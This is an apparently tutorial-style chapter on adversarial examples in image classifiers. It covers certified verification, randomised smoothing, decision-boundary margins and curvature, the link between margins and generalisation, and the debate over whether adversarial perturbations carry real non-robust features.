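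Running the verifier at different budgets finds the minimal perturbation to any desired precision. If the verifier proves that no failure exists within 0.04 and finds one within 0.05, the next budget to try is 0.045. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this in 2017 to construct adversarial examples that were provably the closest possible. They used these examples to show that adversarial training had increased the minimal distance by a factor of 4.2. An attack alone could not have shown this, because the failures it found after adversarial training might have been farther away only because the new network was harder to search.

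The main obstacle to exact verification is the amount of computation it needs. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* described it as often intractable for even modestly sized networks. Most methods that could prove robustness at the time worked only on networks designed with the proof in mind, and the robustness they proved was often orders of magnitude below what attacks suggested for the best defences without proofs. The paper also objects that a proof covers only the particular images that were verified, not new ones. This is a serious limitation for security, but it matters less for checking whether the perturbation found for one image is the smallest.

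Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It builds a new classifier out of the old one, f. To classify x, the new classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. If f gives that answer with probability p, and p is above one half, the new classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

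R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

The formula comes from the case where f has a flat boundary at distance r from x. Noise then leaves the input on the correct side with probability Φ(r/σ). Moving x by r towards the boundary lowers that probability to one half, where the smoothed classifier's answer can change. Setting Φ(r/σ) equal to p gives r = σΦ⁻¹(p). For the same p, no other boundary shape lets a shorter move lower the probability to one half, so for any f, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within distance r of x.

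In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling, which limits the radius the method can certify. If f gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993. For σ = 0.5, that limits R to about 1.23, however robust the smoothed classifier is. Increasing σ raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 28, more than 20 times the radius it certifies. Most ordinary classifiers would do badly on such images, so people usually train f on noisy ones.

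For someone studying f, the main limitation is that the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. At p = 0.99, f can classify up to 1% of the noisy copies differently. An adversarial example for f can therefore be just 0.01 away from x, well inside the certified radius of 1.16.

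## Reading the distance to the decision boundary

Suppose several attacks all find the closest misclassified input at a distance of 0.2 from an image, and the attacks pass every check. This distance alone shows only that the model is fragile at that image. An attacker can learn which kinds of change the model responds to by repeating the search with the perturbation confined to chosen directions and comparing the distances.

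Take the linear classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 again. At (3, 4) the score is 20, and the boundary is 4 units away in ℓ2. If only x₂ may change, the boundary is 5 away, and if only x₁ may change, it is 6.67 away. A step along (4, −3) leaves the score as it was, so the boundary is infinitely far in that direction. In general, if S is the set of directions that the attacker may combine (a subspace), a linear classifier's margin within S is

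|z(x)| / ‖w_S‖

where w_S is the part of the weight vector that lies in S. A small margin marks directions in which the model has large weights. A deep network has no single weight vector, but an attacker can still measure its margin within S, for example by running DeepFool with only the part of each gradient that lies in S.

### Why random noise rarely finds the failure

The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in D dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/D. The same average holds for the square of the vector's component along any fixed direction, including the shortest path to the boundary, so that component is typically about 1/√D in size. If the boundary is flat, half of all random directions lead away from it and never cross it. Along the others, a step of length t typically covers only about t/√D of the distance, so crossing a boundary r away takes a step of about r√D. A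 colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a random step that crosses the boundary is typically about 388 times as long as the shortest one.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to an attacker who may search freely within a random subspace of m dimensions. The smallest adversarial perturbation in that subspace is about √(D/m) times as long as the smallest in the full input space. When m is 1% of D, it is only 10 times as long, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still small if the attacker controls a little of it. The proof allows curved boundaries as long as the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues also compared the formula with measured distances for four trained networks, using 1,000 images for each. With m again at 1% of D, the measured distances were on average 4% to 10% longer than predicted, so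 in random subspaces the boundaries of these networks behave almost as if they were flat.

### From errors in noise to a margin

The share of noisy images that a model gets wrong gives an estimate of its margin. If the boundary is flat and d away, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it matters, however many pixels there are. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the share of mistakes, μ, is therefore

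μ = Φ(−d/σ)

which gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Randomised smoothing uses the same relation to certify the smoothed classifier. The relation gives only an estimate for the original classifier, which depends on the boundary being flat.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a model that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the margin is about 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√D, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for an image with 150,528 values. For the larger image, the nearest error is therefore nearly 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though the model classifies 99% of those copies correctly.

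The relation could fail if the boundary had a different shape. If all the errors around a CIFAR-10 image lay outside a sphere of radius 5.7, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would also be about 1%, but the margin would be 5.7 instead of 0.23. To test whether the relation holds for real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of each image's noisy copies were misclassified, and compared the predicted margin with the distance to the closest error that PGD found. The two were close for most images, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. The largest deviation was in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose margins were larger than predicted. PGD gives only an upper bound on the margin, so some of that excess may come from closer errors that it missed.

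The relation between a network's error rate on noisy copies of an image and the distance to the decision boundary is too rough to replace a search on a single image. For one ImageNet image of a panda, the share of noisy copies that the network labelled "miniature poodle" implied that this class was 0.246 away, but a targeted attack found it at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong class, "indri", at 0.024.

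If the starting point is a noisy image instead of the clean one, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a limit on the distance that holds for any shape of error region. At least half of the noisy copies must lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, and they lie furthest away when the boundary is flat. In the five models that Ford and colleagues measured, the distances were already close to this limit. Such a model can't gain much robustness around noisy images unless it also makes fewer mistakes in noise.

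This makes noise a useful check on a claimed defence, because counting a model's errors on noisy inputs requires no gradient. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had relied on masked gradients, and none did better than an undefended network on images with Gaussian noise. But the check can reject a real improvement. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is more robust to small perturbations but no better in noise, because its boundary is far from flat.

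### Margins and the patterns in the data

Random directions all look alike to a network, but directions chosen with the data in mind do not. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, began with an artificial task in which they knew what the network had to use. Each example had 100 coordinates. One of them separated the two classes, and the other 99 were Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A random rotation then mixed the coordinates, so that the informative direction did not coincide with any single input. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 examples. It classified every test example correctly, and they measured its margins on 1,000 examples. They also trained logistic regression, which can only draw a flat boundary. The median margins were:

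| Directions the perturbation may use | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 directions orthogonal to it | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| A random three-dimensional subspace of those 99 | 102.0 | 193.0 |
| A random three-dimensional subspace of all 100 | 27.90 | 12.08 |

(By their printed formula, the classes sit at +5 and −5 along the informative direction, which would make the margin 5. The measurements fit a gap of 5 between the classes.)

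The network's margin was about 40 times as large in the three-dimensional subspace of pure noise as along the informative direction. The contrast is much weaker in a subspace drawn from all 100 dimensions, because such a subspace almost always overlaps slightly with the informative direction. Someone who measures margins in badly chosen directions can therefore miss the pattern a model depends on.

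A margin of 102 is finite even though the noise carries no information about the class. In logistic regression, this happens because noise in a finite training set correlates slightly with the classes by chance, and training gives it a small weight. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that after one training step of a linear classifier, the weight on the informative direction grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the weight on a noise direction grows only with its square root. More data therefore pushes the boundary further away in the noise directions without removing it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the deep network as approximately invariant to the noise. That description seems too strong for worst-case changes, since the distance of 12.36 is only slightly more than the length of the noise in a typical example, which is about 10, and logistic regression did three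 times better.

Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative in real photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). They measured margins in one frequency band after another on 500 to 1,000 test images. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while the margins on CIFAR-10 were much more even. When they used random directions instead of frequencies, the differences between bands disappeared.

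To test whether the networks have smaller margins at low frequencies because of their architecture rather than the data, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the results. The swap is reversible, so the images lose no information, but a person can no longer recognise them. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins swapped too, with the small ones now at high frequencies. The new pattern did not exactly mirror the old one, and the ImageNet network's accuracy was 68.1% instead of 76.2%, although its training also stopped early. The architecture may therefore have some influence, but the data clearly account for most of the pattern.

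They then removed information instead of moving it, deleting all but the lowest quarter of the frequency components from every CIFAR-10 training image. A network trained on the filtered images had very large margins at high frequencies. So did a network trained first on ordinary CIFAR-10 and then for a few more epochs (passes through the data) on the filtered images, which means that its existing high-frequency boundaries had moved away. A network trained on filtered images classified 89.7% of ordinary images correctly, but a network trained on ordinary images classified only 27.5% of filtered ones correctly, because removing the high frequencies was a large perturbation in directions where its boundary was close.

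In another experiment, a network trained on both low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10 reached 57.3% accuracy on the high-frequency images. After 30 epochs of training on the low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on the high-frequency images fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing, and the high-frequency boundaries disappeared. Another 30 epochs on both versions restored the boundaries and raised that accuracy to 59.1%.

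A large margin shows that a model does not use a pattern, but the pattern may still be informative. Ordinary MNIST networks have large margins at high frequencies, yet a network trained on digits without their low frequencies classified 98.7% of such digits correctly. In another artificial task, networks could switch abruptly between patterns. The classes were separated by a small gap along one direction and alternated in widely spaced stripes along another. When the size of the gap feature was below 0.2, the networks relied on the stripes and almost ignored the gap. Above 0.5, they relied on the gap alone. They classified every test example correctly in both cases, so accuracy did not reveal that the boundary had changed direction.

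The same sensitivity helps explain adversarial training, which also moves training examples only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training were almost entirely low-frequency, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that these small shifts mask some patterns in the training data, so the network stops responding to them. The larger margins came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 93.0% to 82.9% for one CIFAR-10 network.

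Even a few training examples can move the boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 training images with DeepFool's adversarial examples, kept the correct labels, and continued training. The boundary moved far from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbations, but changed much less around a set of 1,000 unaltered images. Accuracy stayed at 90%. So the margin at one image can depend on whether a few particular examples were in the training set.

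### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

A minimal perturbation reveals one direction in which the boundary is close. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for others. They find the closest misclassified input they can, then the closest one whose perturbation is at right angles to the first, then the closest one at right angles to both, and continue until they have 50. Each search minimises

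1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss and κ is a weight that they tune during the search. The result must be misclassified, have valid pixel values and be orthogonal to all earlier perturbations. Earlier studies had clipped pixels to the valid range after choosing the directions, which changes the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this clipping for two published methods on 100 MNIST images, not one pair of directions stayed exactly orthogonal.

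Their main results come from 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and two copies of a ResNet-50, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. For the ordinary network, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.25 crossed the boundary along the first direction for 98 of the 100 images, and along the tenth for 89. At length 0.5, all ten directions crossed it for every image. The adversarially trained network required much longer perturbations. At length 2, the first direction crossed the boundary for 97 images and the tenth for 81. The distance to the boundary grew slowly up to the fiftieth direction, and even the fiftieth perturbation for the ordinary network was hard for people to see.

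Finding 50 orthogonal directions that reach the boundary means that the boundary curves, even though it looks nearly flat in random directions. If the boundary were a plane, then once the search had used the direction perpendicular to it, every orthogonal direction would run parallel to the plane and never meet it. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine boundaries around an image, so the search would find at most nine such directions, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

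The boundary could still be far away between the 50 directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of the directions for each image and searched along each one. The distances grew smoothly as they included more directions, and the boundary was only occasionally much further away between directions than along them. They left out combinations whose boundary point fell outside the valid pixel range, up to 60% of them for the ordinary network. The omitted distances are probably longer, so the true averages are likely to be higher.

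Paiton and colleagues reject two earlier hypotheses: that adversarial examples are isolated points, as Szegedy and colleagues first proposed, and that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. The evidence against both is strong for CIFAR-10, and a larger network gave similar results. The evidence is weaker for MNIST, where they used 500 images and found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of them. Fifty directions are a tiny part of a space with 3,072 dimensions. Only about an eighth of the length of random noise lies in such a subspace, so misclassified inputs can fill a broad region around an image and still be very hard to find by chance.

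### Curvature and neighbouring classes

The curvature of a boundary is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. In many dimensions, a surface has a separate curvature, called a principal curvature, in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. In the earlier example with the score x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, the ellipse bends away from the starting input, (2, 2). The radius at the closest boundary point is about 2.05, so the curvature is about −0.49. If the boundary bends towards the image at the closest point, the radius there can't be smaller than the distance to the image, because another boundary point would then be closer.

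Formulas for the curvature of a decision boundary are easy to get wrong, so Paiton and colleagues tested theirs on spheres, where every principal curvature is one over the radius. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, their formula was accurate to 15 decimal places, while one from earlier work was off by an average of 150. They also replaced the networks' ReLU units with smooth ones, because ReLU units produce a piecewise linear boundary, which has no curvature except at its corners.

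They measured curvature for 50 CIFAR-10 images, using the first ten directions for each. Every boundary point bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. For the ordinary network, the bends away from the image were stronger on average. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than halfway between two test images. It was also more curved within the subspace of close directions than in random ones, which explains how Fawzi and colleagues could find nearly flat boundaries in random subspaces of networks that are also vulnerable in dozens of orthogonal directions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant. A repeat on the larger network gave similar results, but it covered only ten images and eight directions.

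The curvature also limits what a picture can show. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), shows two-dimensional slices of a network's boundary near an image. The boundary looks sharply curved, flat or far away depending on the two directions that define the slice.

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong classes their 50 directions led to. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training spread the perturbations more evenly over the wrong classes for eight of the ten true classes, all except bird and ship. They take this as a sign that the classes around an image become less related to it in meaning. The result is tentative because there were only ten images per class. In the larger network, the spread increased for only six classes, and it decreased for cats, which had one of the largest increases in the ResNet-50. When diagnosing a model,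 it is safer to look at several directions before concluding that the model confuses the right class with the nearest wrong one.

### Whether margins predict accuracy on new data

We might expect a model with larger margins to do better on new images, because those images can differ more from the training images before the model's answer changes. Theory supports this for some simpler classifiers, such as support vector machines. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) tested it on eight groups of trained image classifiers from a public competition, 550 in total. Within each group, all the models learned the same training data almost perfectly but differed in their accuracy on test data. The paper ranked the models in each group by their average margin on up to 5,000 training images and compared this ranking with the one by test accuracy.

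For most groups, the ordinary margin did not predict test accuracy. Similarly, adversarial training enlarges margins but often lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and Mouton and colleagues cite earlier work in which training directly for larger margins did not significantly improve test accuracy.

They suggest that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction that hardly matters for real images. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST digit are black in every training image, for example. A perturbation that brightens them may reach a boundary quickly, but no test digit will ever differ from a training digit in that way. They therefore measured margins only in the directions in which the training images vary most, called the leading principal components. Between three and eight components were enough for each dataset. Their first estimate of this constrained margin is

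(fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖g_S‖

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the logits of the true class and a rival, and g_S is the part of their gradient difference that lies in the chosen subspace. This is the formula for a linear classifier's margin within S, with the gradient in place of the weights. An adapted version of DeepFool then refines the estimate.

The constrained margin predicted test accuracy well, and generally better than margins measured in the input space or in the network's hidden layers. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) replaced the leading components with later ones, such as the 100th to the 109th, and concluded that the leading ones are necessary, so restricting the search is not enough by itself. The two groups of models in this test were selected because the constrained margin had a large advantage there, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

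*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports a much stronger correlation, using the distance an input can move in a given direction before the model's answer changes. As a small network learned MNIST over ten epochs, the average distance rose with test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99. But both tend to rise as a network learns, so this does not show that the better of two finished networks has the larger distances. How the distances changed in different directions is more informative. Between epoch 1 and epoch 50, the average grew from about 7 to 11.5, while the distances in the directions to which the network was most sensitive shrank. The network improved while some of its closest boundaries moved closer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the smallest margin determines accuracy.

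In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measured the size of the boundary instead of its distance from particular images. They sampled random points in a region of the input space and used the fast gradient sign method to check whether a boundary lay within a small distance of each. The share of points near a boundary estimates the volume of a thin layer around it, which is roughly proportional to the boundary's area. They varied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were more accurate when their boundaries were smaller, but the relationship varied by dataset for fully connected networks. The method is less accurate for networks trained for too long, because many gradients vanish and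 the attack misses some boundaries.

*Position* (2025) argues that many predictors of this kind are fragile and recommends using them to compare ways of training rather than as tight guarantees about accuracy. Constrained margins have proved useful for such comparisons on the competition's models, but the plain distance to the closest misclassified input has not, so a model with larger minimal perturbations may well be less accurate on ordinary images.

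## Testing whether a perturbation carries a real pattern from the data

A small perturbation can push an image across a decision boundary by adding a faint pattern that is more common in images of the wrong class, or by exploiting an accident of one training run. Both usually look like noise to a person, but they call for different repairs. The same network retrained from another random start will probably respond to the same pattern, but it probably won't share the accident.

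Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real patterns cause much of the trouble. They work with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Its usefulness is its average agreement with the class:

E[y f(x)]

Its robust usefulness is the agreement that remains after the worst perturbation within the budget:

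E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y f(x + δ) ]

A feature is useful if the first number is positive, and robust if both are. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the class on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can cancel or reverse the prediction.

Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A guess from one pixel is right about 54% of the time. The sum of all the pixels averages +100 or −100 with noise of 10, so a guess from its sign is almost never wrong, and its usefulness is 0.995. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.02 can move the sum by 200, which turns +100 into −100 and gives a robust usefulness of −0.995. Suppose the images also have a patch of 100 pixels that are each on average 0.2 brighter in one class and 0.2 darker in the other, with independent noise of 0.2. The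 patch's average brightness also has a usefulness of 0.995, but the same attack lowers it only to about 0.90. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using either feature, so it will tend to use both.

The definition also includes some odd cases. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part does not help predict the class. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. The case for the hypothesis therefore rests on the experiments.

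### Images rebuilt from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded its activations g(x) in the layer just before the logits. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen training image and changed it by gradient descent to minimise

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

The researchers gave the new image x′ the same label as x. It contained the features that the robust network uses for x, but everything else in it came from a random image and so was unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on these images with standard training and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network.

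| Training images | Training | Accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network partly robust. That is hard to explain if vulnerability to adversarial attacks comes only from the training procedure or the architecture, since both stayed the same.

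The robustness is limited, though. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured 18.9% robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only about 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 grey levels. At 8 grey levels, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, and concluded that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. That seems likely, since gradient descent on the images only has to match the robust network's activations and can add other patterns in the process.

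### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment keeps only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for every training image and used PGD on an ordinary network to push the image towards that class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In a CIFAR-10 image, this typically changes each value by about 2 grey levels. They then labelled each image with its target class. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

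With random target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. A second network, trained with the next class in the list as the target, so that deer were labeled "dog" and dogs were labeled "frog", still got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

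The second version is more surprising, because a network that learned what people see in those images would call a new dog a frog and do worse than guessing on the ordinary test. The network gave the next class in the list for only 16.2% of test images. The images labelled "dog" were photographs of deer, and only the perturbation pointed to dogs. When Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset the same way with a robust network, whose answers such small perturbations rarely change, the new network trained on it gave the correct class for 5.8% of test images and the next one for 65.5%, as common sense predicts.

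So the perturbations contained a pattern that also occurs in unaltered photographs of the target class and helps to identify them. The network learned this pattern even though visible features also predicted the training labels. This does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Each accuracy figure reflects what a network learned from 50,000 perturbations together, so many of them could have carried no real pattern as long as enough others did.

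If the hypothesis is right, adversarial examples made for one model often fool another because both models have learned the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the perturbations.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, independently replicated the wrong-label experiment. Nobody reported a failed replication, but the researchers disagreed about what the results mean.

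Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples without useful features. He trained ten more copies of the network under attack, f, from different random starts. His attack lowers f's loss for the target class t while also lowering the copies' average loss for the true class y:

minimise L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

If a perturbation adds a pattern that all the networks associate with the target, the second term rises. The search therefore has to find changes that mislead f alone. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, it did so easily:

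| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attacks that also fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct answers on ordinary images after training on the perturbed ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Answers that match the next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The two lower rows come from repeating the experiment with shifted labels. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to associate the visible content with its wrong label, and almost nothing else. Results with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 were similar. The same network therefore has both kinds of adversarial example close to the same images, and which kind you find depends on the search method.

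Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to learn a function that changes sharply between similar images, which brought the decision boundary close to nearly every image.

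Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who ran the original experiments, reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim only that some do, so removing a model's accidental flaws will not make it robust. They also point out that other networks are not fooled by Nakkiran's perturbations and learn nothing from them, as their account of transfer predicts. Both points seem right. But the original paper's title overstates what its experiments show, and Nakkiran's result matters more to someone examining a single perturbation, because a successful attack does not show whether the perturbation uses a useful feature or an accidental flaw.

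### Could the information come from somewhere else?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on those images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained only on those pictures and labels reached 91% accuracy on real digits. Wallace concludes that the original experiment is a form of distillation, in which one model's outputs transfer what it has learned to another model.

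This shows that good test accuracy after training on wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence about perturbations. In Wallace's experiments, the labels came from the first model, so they could carry what it had learned to the second. For example, a horse on grass labelled "frog" trains the second model to associate green with frogs. In the experiment with shifted labels, however, a fixed rule determined the labels, so only the perturbations could carry what the first model had learned. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their experiment distils features, but reply that it could not have worked if those features were useless on ordinary images.

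Random target classes may also let robust features leak into the training data. A perturbation towards "ship" may add a little of the blue that people also associate with ships. Since random labels have no other connection with the visible content, the network could learn from even a faint trace of a robust feature. Goh measured this leakage in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) by training a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images was 23.5% after training on the random-target data and 6.8% after training on the shifted-target data. Leakage may account for a larger share of the total accuracy than Goh suggests, because he compares 23.5% with 88%, the total from the nine-class ImageNet experiment, while the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. A non-linear classifier might also find more leakage. Goh found none with shifted targets, so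 that version is much better evidence.

It also answers Goh's worry about mixed features. If the perturbations had reversed only the useless, fragile part of a mixed feature, the useful part would still have matched the visible class. The new network would then have learned to connect that part with the wrong label and done badly on ordinary images.

### The same directions carry accuracy and vulnerability

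In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) tested the attacked network itself, without training another. They looked for directions in input space to which the network responds in much the same way whatever the starting image. For each class, they used DeepFool to find points on the boundary, averaged the boundary's curvature at those points over many images, and sorted the directions from most to least curved. When they moved images along a strongly curved direction, the score for the associated class rose or fell along a similar curve for most images, while moving them along flat directions hardly changed the scores.

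They then asked whether the network needs these directions for ordinary images. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen directions, the part of an image x that lies within them is

x_Q = QQᵀx

Jetley and colleagues replaced every image with only its part along selected directions and measured the accuracy. In many cases, the network needed only a fairly small number of strongly curved directions to classify both training and test images about as well as before. The flattest directions contributed almost nothing. When they confined DeepFool to different sets of directions, it needed the smallest perturbations in the sets that mattered most for accuracy. They found the same pattern with a simpler method, which collects the DeepFool perturbations for many images and finds the directions that account for most of their variation.

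If this is right, a defence that discards the vulnerable directions should also cost accuracy, and the network should remain vulnerable along the directions it keeps. Jetley and colleagues tested that by shrinking images for AlexNet, an ImageNet network, from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. The original DeepFool perturbations now changed the answer for only 41.65% of images instead of all of them, which looks like a gain in robustness. When Jetley and colleagues made the same perturbations ten times longer, still only about 1.5% of the length of a typical image, the figure rose to 88.30%. (Some of these changes come from the blurring itself, because the comparison is with the network's answers on the original images.)

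Jetley and colleagues conclude that a separate concept of adversaries is unnecessary as long as networks use features in this way. Nakkiran later showed that some perturbations cause errors in only one copy of a network, so that conclusion is too strong. Still, the experiments by Jetley and colleagues show that the perturbations DeepFool usually finds lie along directions the network needs to classify ordinary inputs.

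### Real patterns, noise and artefacts

Li and colleagues doubt that a pattern should count as useful if only one training method can exploit it. They used four methods to train networks on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features. One was ordinary supervised training. The other three do not use labels. Contrastive learning matches altered versions of the same image, masked modelling fills in missing patches, and diffusion training removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on top of each network to predict the labels, and divided its test accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with ordinary images.

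On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with diffusion. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to a training method, and compare them with the meaningless marks an attacker can plant in training data to control a model's answers.

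That comparison goes too far, because non-robust features help to classify unaltered photographs and a planted mark does not. The low ratios also have a less damaging explanation. Training without labels does little to make a model learn a faint pattern when most of the image shows something else, so a model's failure to learn it doesn't prove that the pattern is missing from the data. Still, the result shows that a feature's usefulness depends partly on how the model learns.

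A third possibility, besides a real pattern and noise, is an artefact, which is a regular and repeatable product of the way an instrument interacts with what it measures. Lens flare is one example. Another is the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when someone approximates a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. Next to the jump, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's value there. It might help someone time a heartbeat, but it could lead to a serious mistake in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

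Non-robust features could be like that. They would then predict the class on ordinary photographs and transfer to other networks, because similar networks process images in similar ways. The experiments with wrong labels can rule out noise but not an artefact, since the second network is the same kind of instrument as the first.

One way to check whether a pattern is an artefact is to vary the method. If it appears under very different architectures, objectives and settings, it is more likely to belong to the data. A pattern that only one kind of network detects is harder to interpret, because it could still be real. Some animals have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot. Better evidence of an artefact would be a known cause, such as a design choice that makes the pattern appear and disappear. Researchers traced the checkerboard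 textures in early computer-generated images to the way the networks enlarged an image from one layer to the next, and could then predict and reduce them. Nobody has yet given a comparable account of non-robust features in general.

A pattern that predicts the right label on average can still push a model towards the wrong answer on a particular picture, even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinarily trained models on unmodified photographs, and attributes this to the interaction between standard training and the structure of natural images.

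### Testing a perturbation of your own

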